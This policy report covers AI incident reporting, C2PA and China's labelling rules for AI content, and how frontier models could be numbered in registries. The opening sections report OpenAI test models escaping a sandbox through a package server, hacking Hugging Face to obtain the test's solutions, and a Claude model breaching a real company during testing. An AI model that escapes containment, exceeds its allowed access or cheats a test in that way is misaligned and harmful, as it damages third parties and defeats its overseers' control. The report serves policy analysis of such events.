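In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in a closed environment. The models found a flaw in a server that supplied the environment with software packages and used the flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and obtained the solutions to the test. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

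Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. The next day the AI Incident Database opened record 1604, which now has 12 reports. Its editors dated the event 11 July because Hugging Face had mentioned activity over the weekend before its disclosure. The OECD monitor's entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July.

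| Record | Date of the event | Model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, no. 1604 | 11 July | GPT-5.6 Sol and an "unidentified pre-release OpenAI model" |
| OECD monitor | 21 July | Several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol |
| EU AI Office | Not public | Not public |
| California | No report required | No report required |
| New York | Duty had not begun | Duty had not begun |
| China | No known duty | No known duty |

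The two public records name the same companies, describe the same basic event and have one model in common. But a program that matched entries by date would treat them as different incidents. Later coverage would probably make the records differ more. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, articles about a lawsuit belong under number 1604, whereas the OECD's four-day limit would probably put them in a new entry.

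Names translate badly. The title of AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1604* (2026), a machine-translated Japanese page, keeps the incident number but turns the victim's name into something like "hug-face" and translates "production" with a word that suggests making films.

Unidentified models are a harder problem. The AI Incident Database (2026) could not name a model that OpenAI had not yet released. Its Record 1629 describes an unnamed Claude model that scanned about 9,000 internet targets during a test for Anthropic and broke into a real company's application. If either model later went on sale, nobody outside its developer could connect the product to its record. The Commission may already hold a notice about each model, but the notices have no public numbers.

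OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the event. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the law required this report but may not require one for future incidents. The Act defines an incident by the harm that results, so a similar escape that caused no damage might not count.

California's SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in caused neither. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, called the veto a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity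 incidents*.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November under a general law on unfair business practices. The complaint claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. It also accuses the company of refusing to give details and of answering subpoenas largely with blog posts and other public material. No court has yet tested these claims. In the same month, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and where the EU was affected, Uuk notes. The request suggests that the reports the Commission had already received did not give a full count.

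If the complaint describes them accurately, most of those 80 events would not qualify for the AI Incident Database even if OpenAI published them, because a test contained by the company's own safeguards is not a harm, and the editors' rules don't count it as a near harm. The OECD could classify the events as hazards, but only if the press reported them.

### Secret reports and shared data

Developers and regulators have good reasons to keep some reports confidential. An account of how a model escaped its test environment could help others repeat the attack before engineers fix the flaw. Reports about chatbots and suicide may contain a dead person's private conversations. Fear of lawsuits also makes companies less candid. McGregor observes that the data a company needs to make a product safer is also evidence for people who want to sue over it, which makes accidents politically harder to discuss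 than security flaws. In the California case, a number that OpenAI allegedly gave the attorney general's office is now in a public complaint against the company, which will probably make other developers more cautious about what they report.

None of this justifies hiding incidents from regulators, and secrecy does harm even when regulators know everything. Engineers at other companies could learn from the OpenAI and Anthropic escapes because the details became public. If both accounts had stayed in government files, each developer would have had to discover the same weakness in its own tests.

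Aviation handles the conflict by keeping the people who learn from mistakes separate from those who punish them. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, with representatives from the countries of the manufacturer and the airline, and sends basic data in a standard format to the UN's aviation agency. American pilots can also report their own errors through a scheme run by NASA, not by the Federal Aviation Administration, which can penalise them. NASA removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. AI Incident Database material partly attributes an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 to aviation's habit of self-examination.

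*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine safety-critical industries and discusses whether a regulator or another agency should run an incident reporting system. The EU has chosen a regulator, the AI Office, which receives reports about the most capable models and also enforces the rules against their developers. Companies may therefore report little beyond what the law plainly requires. Aviation also has an advantage that a neutral agency alone would not give AI regulators. Every aircraft has a registration mark and a type that investigators everywhere recognise, so reports from a dozen countries on the same type are easy to combine.

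A common format would help less than its supporters hope if the reports stay secret. Suppose that in one year the EU announces four serious incidents, California three and New York three, all reported using the OECD's questions. The totals would be comparable, but nobody could add them to find the number of different incidents, because a developer may have reported the same one to all three governments. That number could be anywhere from four to ten.

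Regulators could solve this without publishing the reports. The first authority to receive one could give the event a random number, and the developer would quote that number in every later report. The three authorities could then compare lists of numbers without showing one another their files, much as people can use a reserved CVE number while the flaw is still secret. If each model also had a number, they could see whether several events involved the same one. A list of model numbers might embarrass a developer whose model kept appearing, but it would not reveal how anyone had attacked the model.

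Regulators would need legal permission as well as a common format to share the details of incident reports. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed an agreement to protect it. California's SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not list foreign regulators. If OpenAI filed the same report in Sacramento and Brussels, Californian officials might not be allowed to tell their European counterparts that they had received it.

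## C2PA and China's labelling standard for AI-generated content

An incident report about a faked video is easier to write if the file records which tool made it. Many American technology companies use a standard called C2PA to label images, audio and video with their provenance, meaning where they came from and how they have changed since. China has required its own format since 1 September 2025. Both kinds of record identify a file and the company behind it, but only sometimes the AI model. They are still useful evidence about model registries because China and the West already run separate systems for the same purpose.

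### How C2PA ties a record to a file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, maintains the standard that shares its initials. Suppose an imaginary company called Lacquer runs an image generator, and a customer asks it for a picture of a flooded temple. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) describes the record, called a manifest, that Lacquer's software would attach:

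1. The software writes "assertions", which are statements about the image. They give the time of creation, the name of the generator and a source type from a fixed list. For an image that comes entirely from AI, the type is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia".
2. It calculates a hash of the file, a short string that comes out differently if anyone alters the data. C2PA calls this the "hard binding", and each standard manifest must contain exactly one.
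3. It lists the assertions in a "claim".
4. It signs the claim with Lacquer's private key and adds a certificate, in which an outside authority vouches that the key belongs to Lacquer.
5. It stores the manifest inside the image file, or in a separate file that accompanies it.

A program called a validator checks a manifest by recalculating the hash and testing the signature. The hash no longer matches if somebody repaints the temple, and the signature test fails if somebody rewrites the assertions. When an editing program such as Photoshop crops the picture properly, it adds a new manifest that refers back to Lacquer's, so the file includes a record of its history.

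A valid manifest does not show that a picture is truthful. Lacquer could sign a false statement, and the manifest would still be valid. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. Their report is from Microsoft, which co-founded the coalition.

Lacquer may also add an optional assertion with the model's type, name and identifier. In C2PA's example, the identifier is a web address on the developer's own site. This works well because domain names are already unique and the developer needs no new issuer. But the developer still decides whether to name the model at all.

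### The list of trusted signers

Anybody can create a key and sign a manifest as "Lacquer", so validators use the C2PA trust list to decide which certificates to believe. The list contains certification authorities, the companies that issue certificates, and not the many products that sign images. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, products in C2PA's certification scheme must use a certificate that leads back to an authority on the list, and validators in the scheme must consult the list. Another list covers time-stamping services, which confirm when somebody signed a file so that the signature can still be checked after the certificate expires.

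The trust list resembles the root of the DNS. It is short, software everywhere depends on it, and the bodies on it deal with everyone below them. But an entry in the trust list implies a judgment that the authority checks its customers properly, whereas a DNS root entry only shows where to send a query.

Two C2PA trust lists are in use. C2PA froze the interim list from its early years on 1 January 2026, when the official list took over. The Content Authenticity Initiative's documentation says its own checking site, Verify, still uses the interim list and is due to switch "at some point". An image signed with a certificate from the official list could therefore pass in one tool and appear on Verify as the work of an unknown signer. This split was unintended and should end when Verify switches.

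### China's visible and hidden labels

China's internet regulator, the CAC, and three other government bodies published labelling rules in March 2025. The technical details are in a national standard, GB 45438-2025, which Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* describes as having nearly the force of law.

The standard requires two kinds of label. For pictures, the visible label is a line of text at an edge or corner stating that AI generated or synthesised the content. Its characters must be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side is long, or 54 pixels if that side is 1,080 pixels. A video must show its label for at least two seconds at the start. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

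The hidden label is a line of text in the file's metadata, the descriptive data that accompanies the content. Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling Method for Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines seven fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, 3 if the platform suspects it |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the service that generated it |
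| ProduceID | That service's unique number for the item |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from the generating service |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that distributes it |
| PropagateID | That platform's unique number for the item |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the platform |

Two services may use the same ProduceID, so the provider's name or code is needed to distinguish the items, as the issuer's prefix is in a Legal Entity Identifier. China published rules for constructing provider codes along with the standard, but the standard also accepts a plain name, so one company can still appear under several spellings. IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements*, from the news industry's technical standards body, notes that no globally recognised system exists for numbering individual pieces of content.

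China's standard makes the hidden label's security fields optional, so the label doesn't need a signature. An August 2025 guide, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata* (2025), sets out a format for signing the label and binding it to the content. If Lacquer leaves the security fields empty, anyone with a metadata editor can put a competitor's name in the ContentProducer field.

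China relies more on legal duties than on cryptography, and it spreads them widely. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a review by the Oxford China Policy Lab, traces them along the supply chain:

- Generating services, which must also go through China's filing process, put the hidden label in every file and the visible one on content that could mislead the public. A customer may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service must then keep a record for at least six months.
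- Platforms look for the hidden label and put a notice on posts that contain it. If there is no label, they still add a notice when the user declares the use of AI or their own detectors suspect it.
- App stores ask developers whether an app generates content with AI, and Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) adds that they must check the labelling materials.
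- Users declare AI content when they post it.

ByteDance was working with two formats before the state chose one. In May 2024 its international app TikTok began to label AI content by reading metadata from other companies' tools. Feng reported in the *South China Morning Post* that its Chinese app Douyin had published a separate standard, which the rest of the industry had not yet adopted. National pride may have influenced the official choice. The Huanqiu commentary *给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识* calls the rules a Chinese voice in the global debate, though it also argues that countries with different techniques share the same aim.

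### One image in two markets

Lacquer sells its generator in China and in Europe, so it wants the temple picture to satisfy both systems. One file can hold both records. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025) explains that the Chinese label in a JPEG image goes into a general-purpose metadata section. The C2PA manifest has its own container. The Chinese standard allows only one hidden label per file, but this most naturally means one copy of the Chinese fields. A C2PA manifest does not follow their format, so it should not count as a second label.

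The table shows what each side's software would do with the file. "No duty" means the Chinese rules do not require a platform to look at that part, though it may choose to.

| Part of the file | Platform in China | C2PA validator abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Visible words in the corner | Accepts them as the visible label | Treats them as part of the picture |
| Label = 1 | Reads it and adds a notice to the post | Ignores it |
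| ContentProducer and ProduceID | Reads them | Ignores them |
| ContentPropagator and PropagateID | Writes in its own name or code and number | Ignores the meaning but detects the change |
| C2PA source type | No duty | Reports that AI made the image |
| C2PA software name and time | No duty | Can display them |
| C2PA model identifier, if present | No duty | Can display it |
| C2PA signature and certificate | No duty | Checks them against the trust list |
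| C2PA hash | No duty | Recalculates it |

Lacquer has to write the Chinese label before signing the file, because adding the label later would change the file and break the hash. Suppose the customer then posts the picture on the Chinese platform Rednote, which enters its own code in the distribution fields, as expected under Chinese law. If a friend downloads the picture from Rednote and uploads it to a European site, the European validator will find that the hash no longer matches and report the file as altered, though nobody has edited the picture.

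Lacquer could avoid this by leaving the Chinese fields out of the hash, since C2PA lets signers exclude some metadata. But then anyone could change those fields without detection. A better solution would be for Rednote to sign a new manifest that records its change and refers to Lacquer's manifest, though Rednote would need a certificate from an authority on C2PA's list.

If the customer posts the picture on a Western platform first, both records may disappear, because many platforms discard metadata when they process an upload. A Chinese platform that later receives the copy must rely on the user's honesty or its own detector. From January 2027, California will bar large platforms from stripping provenance data that complies with a recognised standard. C2PA manifests should qualify, but nobody has tested whether the Chinese label does.

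Software could translate much of one record into the other. A fully AI-generated source type becomes Label 1, and the name in the certificate becomes the ContentProducer. But some entries have no counterpart. C2PA has separate values for a wholly synthetic image and a photograph edited with AI, but the Chinese label doesn't distinguish them. The Chinese values for "may be" and "suspected" record a platform's doubts about someone else's file, while C2PA's source types record what the signer states about its own work.

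### European and Californian duties

The EU and California began to require machine-readable marks on the same day, 2 August 2026. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers synthetic audio, images, video and text, and requires marking methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The July amendments to the Act gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. People and organisations that use AI professionally must also disclose deepfakes, and services must tell people when they are talking to a machine.

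The EU published a code of practice in June to help companies comply. Its signatories promise to mark AI content with common icons from the EU's AI Office, according to IPTC (2026). The code covers error rates and whether marks survive editing, but OCPL notes that it sets no numerical thresholds.

According to *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* (Katz, 2026), California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to embed marks that are hard to remove and offer a free tool for reading provenance data. A ban on stripping this data takes effect in 2027, and from 2028 new cameras, phones and voice recorders must sign what they record unless the user turns the feature off. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day is a separate violation, so one non-compliant product could cost its maker about $1.8 million a year.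 Europe's maximum fines for labelling breaches are the same as for breaches of its rules on general-purpose models.

Neither law names C2PA, yet Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all indicated that they will use it. Katz attributes this to its growing adoption and its ability to work across products. He heads policy at Encypher, which sells provenance technology, so he has an interest in the trend, but the laws also encourage companies to adopt C2PA. A company cannot be sure that its images will stay out of the EU and California, and marking everything in one format is simpler than running two versions of its product. The format is free to license. The EU law calls for interoperable marks, and interoperability is easier to show for a format that other companies' software already reads. California's ban on stripping protects only marks that follow a standard, so a company with a private format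 could lose its marks when content is uploaded.

These laws therefore strengthen C2PA's network effect without requiring its use. The EU and California specify what the marks must achieve and leave the format to companies, whereas financial regulators named the Legal Entity Identifier in their rules and China wrote its seven fields into a national standard. The EU and California can switch to a better format without amending the law, but they have no formal say in how C2PA runs its trust list. C2PA adoption still has gaps, since Apple has not committed to the standard and the image generator Midjourney does not attach manifests.

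### Labels that go missing

China has the longest experience of compulsory labels, and the results are mixed. OCPL found that generating services usually label their output but treat the rules as a commercial opportunity. ByteDance's Dreamina puts visible marks on free users' images and removes them for paying customers. The company's overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, omits the marks by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN and post the results at home. Jiang (2026) reported in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that in April 2026 the CAC summoned the operators of Dreamina and two other ByteDance products, the video editor CapCut and the character app Catbox, for failing to label AI content effectively.

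Platforms miss a good deal of unlabelled AI content. A researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote in February 2026, and OCPL still found obvious ones there and on WeChat in June. Neither drew a random sample, so the share of AI content that goes unlabelled is unknown. The CAC reported clearing 960,000 problematic items in two months, including items removed for other offences. People in China upload more than 130 million videos a day, which makes about one removal for every 8,000 videos. At that volume, officials cannot police the system by hand, though the ratio is weak evidence of how many videos broke the rules.

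Detection software fills only part of the gap. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91% on fully synthetic images and 55% on real photographs that AI had edited in one area. Detectors also flag human work as AI-generated. Some digital artists in China now livestream themselves drawing to prove that their work is their own.

A screenshot removes both the hidden label and the C2PA manifest. C2PA's answer is a "soft binding", which lets software find a lost manifest from the picture. It can be either an invisible watermark that holds a reference number or a fingerprint, a code computed from the picture's appearance that software looks up in a database. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested dozens of these methods in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. With the fingerprint methods set to make at most one false match in ten million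 comparisons, the best one licensed for commercial use recognised 65% of altered images, and one built on non-commercial training data recognised 75.5%.

At an error rate of one in ten million, a service that holds ten million images should expect about one false match per search, because it compares each query with all of them. The user would then see another picture's history attached to theirs. Watermarks avoid this search, but their detectors also make errors. The built-in detectors of one family, TrustMark, detected a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, which is why Kazempourradi and colleagues advise checking for the specific number expected. The two methods can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed the fingerprint of 62% of images so much that one open fingerprint standard no longer matched them.

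### The 2026 critique

Manifests can be stripped from files, a known limit of C2PA, but the most serious criticism concerns files whose manifests are intact. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed the specification and tested products that follow it. They concluded that C2PA does not achieve its stated aims of detecting changes to the record and to the protected parts of the file.

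In the clearest example from Golaszewski and colleagues, Adam Horshack found a way to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-generated image as if the camera had taken it. Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature as valid, while another approved validator reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that the certificate had been cancelled. C2PA makes checking for cancellation optional for privacy reasons, since asking an online service about a certificate can reveal what a person is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that downloadable lists of cancelled certificates would protect privacy better, and that C2PA forbids them.

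They also replaced the time-stamp on a signed image, and no validator flagged the change because the signed data doesn't refer to the time-stamp. They changed the location on a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which was possible because Google had left that field outside the hash so that users could remove it for privacy. An image from an Arizona state government pilot passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a signature that lasts one year is of limited use to them.

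Each of these demonstrations used a few files. They show that forgery is possible, but not that it is common, and some of the faults are in particular products. The disagreement between validators is harder to excuse, because the purpose of a shared standard is that everyone who checks a file gets the same answer.

C2PA (2025) had already conceded part of the critique, describing its system as "not a cure-all for misinformation". In a report published three months before the critique, Microsoft acknowledged that ordinary offline cameras cannot provide high-confidence records. It also warned of "reversal" attacks, which make real content look fake. For example, a forger might use an AI tool to change a few pixels of a genuine photograph so that platforms label it as AI-modified. Microsoft advised companies to pair manifests with watermarks and to show the public only high-confidence results.

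Golaszewski and colleagues acknowledge that version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns, and C2PA's July guide for AI developers still relies on it. The US Department of Defense's *Content Credentials* urges organisations to start preparing to use the technology, but one of the critique's co-authors works at the National Security Agency, part of the same department.

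### Who decides which signers to trust

C2PA chooses which certification authorities to list, and these authorities issue certificates to products that have passed its conformance programme. SSL.com, a Houston company, announced in September 2025 that it had joined the list. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) explains that the programme's initial phase let companies declare for themselves that they met the requirements, because audits would have delayed the launch. Golaszewski and colleagues found in 2026 that approval still depended largely on the companies' own reports and involved no inspection of source code.

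Katz objects that private companies are policing themselves, since firms such as Adobe build the signing tools and also help set the rules for them. He suggests that libraries, archives and museums could act as independent custodians. Another model is the Legal Entity Identifier, which private issuers run day to day under a committee of public regulators. No comparable public body oversees C2PA, although European and Californian law now gives companies strong reasons to use its standard.

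Chinese-owned companies can evidently gain influence in C2PA. TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026), three months after the CAC summoned the operators of TikTok's sister apps over their labels. Chinese companies can also apply to have their products approved. C2PA's description of the approval programme sets technical and security conditions and does not mention nationality. A Chinese certification authority could in principle join the trust list if it met the same policy.

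Politics could still affect C2PA's list, because C2PA operates under the Linux Foundation, an American nonprofit that has to obey US sanctions. C2PA would also find it harder to refuse a government's request to remove somebody than ICANN did when it turned Ukraine down, because C2PA is supposed to remove authorities that behave badly. Microsoft's report recommends that C2PA update its list regularly after security incidents. A government could present a political demand as a security concern, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

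If C2PA removed a Chinese authority, that authority's customers would appear as unknown signers in validators that follow the official list. China could respond with its own list, containing both C2PA's authorities and Chinese ones, and require validators at home to use it. This would be Mueller's Type 2 competition, with one list longer than the other. It could hardly become a Type 3 conflict, because signing keys are random numbers so long that two companies will not end up with the same one. Validators in Shanghai and Stuttgart would show the same name on the certificate and differ only in whether they treated it as trusted.

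## What a frontier-model identifier would name, and who could issue it

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) relies on company law to settle where one company ends and the next begins. AI models have no such boundary. People use the word "model" for a product, a dated version of the product, the weights, and sometimes a whole family of descendants. An identifier has to refer to one of these, and the choice affects who could issue it.

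### Products, versions and weights

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 for all customers and Claude Mythos 5.2 for organisations that apply for it. They are one underlying model under two names, as were the first Fable and Mythos in June. The 5.1 versions were also split between general and restricted access, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

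One product can also contain two models. When a customer asked Fable 5 about certain topics in hacking, biology or chemistry, the service had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Even at 1%, a service with a million sessions a day would have 10,000 in which Opus wrote part of the conversation. If one of those customers reported a dangerous answer "from Fable 5", an investigator could spend weeks testing the wrong model.

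The model behind a name can also change. In OpenAI's service, "gpt-4o" is an alias for whichever version OpenAI currently supplies under that name, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to a fixed snapshot. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) classes reliance on the alias as a programming fault, because the provider can change the weights, hidden instructions or safety filters without notice.

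Engineers who run models have run into the same difficulty. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, uses the model name on a server to direct requests and a manifest stored beside the weights to record which version is running. Engineers can then swap versions under one name without losing track of them, but customers see only the name.

Engineers also disagree on what counts as a version. *TensorHub* (2026), a system for moving weights between machines during training, assigns a new version number after every training step, so one run can produce thousands. *Gypscie* (2026), a system for managing models on several platforms, creates a new version after a minor change to the code and has a separate test for what counts as a new model. Both rules suit their designers, but a regulator needs a new entry whenever the public starts to use different weights.

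### Copies and descendants

Open models exist in many copies. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, so many open models also appear on ModelScope, a hub started by Alibaba. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that others spread through less regulated channels, including dark-web forums. *Gypscie* treats the same weights on two platforms as two copies of one model. A registry would have to do the same, or it would list every popular Chinese model as two models.

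Models derived from other models are harder to number. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on extra data, so the result starts from its parent's weights. Distillation trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, and the two may have no weights in common. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Hugging Face's count of more than 300,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, about three times the number of software flaws expected to be added to the CVE list in 2026. Numbering them all in a frontier registry would be neither useful nor necessary, since most are small variants. The registry could number the parent and give a descendant its own entry only if the descendant is also a frontier model.

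*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone. These methods suit fine-tuned models, but they are little help when a company distils its model from a rival's secret one (the "teacher"), because researchers don't have the teacher's weights to compare. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose requiring developers of distilled models to include a field linking to the teacher's record. They put the field in the section on energy use so that readers can count the electricity used for the teacher, but it could also help trace a defect from teacher to student.

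Many developers would prefer to leave the teacher-model field blank. Fable 5's safeguards divert some requests connected with distillation, so a company that named Fable as its teacher might be admitting that it had got around them. The field also needs to identify a specific version of the teacher, because an alias such as "GPT-4o" can refer to different versions over time.

Outsiders can often identify a model's family without being able to identify the model. In August 2026 OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, offered a model called Ox Alpha without naming its developer. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) compared Ox Alpha's published settings with those of 422 models in the catalogue and ruled out all but the GLM-5.3 line from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Ox Alpha also divided long texts into the same number of pieces as GLM models did. These clues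 pointed to Zhipu on 23 August, three days before the company confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash and released the weights.

The audit identified the right family but could not have singled out GLM-5.3-Flash, because that model has a new architecture and shares only its tokenizer with its relatives. This was one case, and an easy one in that Zhipu had left its usual settings in place. OpenRouter has since removed the Ox Alpha entry, so a mid-August complaint about "Ox Alpha" now refers to a name no longer listed there.

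### File hashes

A file of model weights can be identified by its hash, which nobody needs to issue. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Hugging Face in New York and ModelScope in China can each hash the same file and get the same result without contacting each other.

Clashes are so unlikely that no one has to check for them:

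1. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, or about 1.16 × 10⁷⁷.
2. A million files make about 5 × 10¹¹ different pairs.
3. Each pair has one chance in 1.16 × 10⁷⁷ of matching by accident, so the chance of any clash is about 5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 1.16 × 10⁷⁷, or 4 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

The full string is awkward to print in a court order or read out over the phone, but shortening it brings the clashes back. The first eight characters allow only about 4.3 billion combinations, so a million files would produce about 116 clashing pairs. An identifier short enough for people to type therefore needs an issuer to prevent duplicates.

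A hash also identifies only an exact file. If someone slightly alters one of GLM-5.3-Flash's 320 billion weights, no user will notice, but the file's hash will change completely. A host that wanted to evade an order against a listed hash could do this in seconds. Ordinary maintenance also changes hashes. Hosts compress weights so that a model will run on cheaper machines. Large models come in many separate files, and regrouping the same weights into larger files changes every hash.

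*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to hash each component of a model separately. Variants would then have matching hashes for any components they share. This would expose fine-tuning that left some layers unchanged and, if everyone divided models into components the same way, repackaged copies. It would not catch someone who changed every component slightly.

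*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that many AI agents from one release may share a model hash. A hospital's assistant and a gambling site's chatbot, for example, could run identical weights with different instructions. An incident report therefore also has to identify the operator, and the LEI would be enough for that.

The public cannot hash a closed model because its weights are not published. The developer could still give a regulator the hash without revealing anything useful about the weights, and an inspector could later use it to confirm that the same weights were on the company's servers. If thieves published an unaltered copy, the hash would identify it. Customers see only the model's answers, so they could not use the hash to check which model produced them.

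### A record with two levels

These problems are manageable if each record has two levels. The upper level describes a model and lists the products built on it. The lower level has one entry for each exact set of weights the developer has released, with its hash where possible. The table shows an example record for an open model and one for a closed model. The FM numbers are invented.

| | Open model | Closed model |
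|---|---|---|
| **Model level** | | |
| Number | FM-0001 | FM-0002 |
| Developer | Zhipu AI, with its LEI | Anthropic, with its LEI |
| Products and other names | GLM-5.3-Flash, earlier Ox Alpha | FM-0002-A, Claude Fable 5.2; FM-0002-B, Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Release | Weights published 26 August 2026 | Products launched 9 November 2026 |
| Parent or teacher | For Zhipu to declare; researchers can test for a parent | For Anthropic to declare |
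| **File level** | | |
| Number | FM-0001.1 | FM-0002.1 |
| SHA-256 hash | Anyone with the weights can calculate it | Only Anthropic can calculate it; a regulator could hold it |
| Who can run the weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Anthropic and the hosts it authorises |
| Next entry, .2 | When Zhipu publishes changed weights | When Anthropic reports a change |

The record is deliberately brief, and each government keeps test results and legal status in its own files. An order to suspend only Mythos 5.2 would cite FM-0002-B.

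Someone still has to decide when a model gets a new upper-level number. A simple rule would be to issue one whenever the developer gives the model a new public version name, as Anthropic did in going from 5.1 to 5.2. Developers could abuse this rule by calling a major change a minor update. The lower level would limit that abuse, because an accurate list of files would show that the weights had changed and when.

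Outsiders can check almost everything in the open model's record, including the hash, but they have to take Anthropic's word for nearly everything at the file level of the closed model's record unless a law gives inspectors access. A voluntary system would therefore be least reliable for closed models, which include the most capable ones.

### Three designs and four tests

A single international registry would issue every number and keep every record. Vidal and Monperrus propose a nonprofit for AI authors that would work this way, funded by members' annual fees. Its board would include publishers, universities and AI developers so that no single group could control it, and anyone could copy its software and data.

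A federated system, like the LEI, has a common format and many issuers that each control their own part. In such a system, each FM number would begin with its issuer's prefix.

Countries could also keep entirely separate registries and link them with mapping tables. The design by McKernon and colleagues could turn into either of the last two arrangements, since it has no shared number. They hope registries would help countries respond jointly to an unforeseen emergency, but officials would then have little time to work out which entries matched.

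The table compares how the three designs would cope with four events, all of which have happened, at least in part, to other systems.

| Event | Single registry | Federated system | Separate registries with mapping tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder stops paying | No new numbers for anyone | One issuer stops and others can take over its models | Each registry carries on, but the tables may go out of date |
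| The host state orders a removal | The official entry disappears for everyone | One issuer deletes the entry and the others keep a copy | The entry disappears in one country |
| A state forbids disclosure | An empty entry, or none | The issuer can publish a bare number | Outsiders cannot match the entry to their own |
| A developer never registers | A gap, unless the registry may act alone | A gap, or provisional numbers from several issuers | A gap in some countries |

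A registry of frontier models could lose its funding, although it would be cheap to run because there are so few models. If it cost $2 million a year and registered 50 models annually, a fee of $40,000 per model would cover it, which is tiny compared with the cost of training one. But the registry would then depend on a handful of companies whose compliance it was supposed to check. Government funding can lapse, as it nearly did for the CVE list when its American contract almost ran out in 2025. In a federated system, the other registries could continue if one lost its funding, and the LEI's largest issuer has closed without any company losing its code. The tables mapping identifiers between registries are the most likely to be neglected, since each government would pay for its own registry first and might regard the tables as someone else's job.

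The government of the country that hosts a registry might ban a model and also order its entry deleted, though a ban does not require deletion. If the American order of June 2026 had also deleted two registry entries, hospitals abroad would have been left with incident reports citing numbers nobody could look up. A single registry run by an American nonprofit would have to obey such an order. A body created by treaty normally has immunity from its host's courts, though its members could still pressure it through their votes and financial contributions. Instead of immunity, a federated system needs only a rule that every issuer keeps a copy of the full list and nobody ever reuses a number.

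**A state forbids disclosure.** This is the hardest event for mapping tables, because matching two entries means comparing facts about them, and the comparison stops if Beijing or Washington classifies those facts. An issuer in a federated system could publish only "FM-0003, reserved" and let the developer quote that number abroad, like a reserved CVE number. Two regulators who each held the hash of the same secret weights could also compare hashes privately. Neither method works for a model whose existence is secret, such as one that only an intelligence agency uses, and no registry is likely to include such models.

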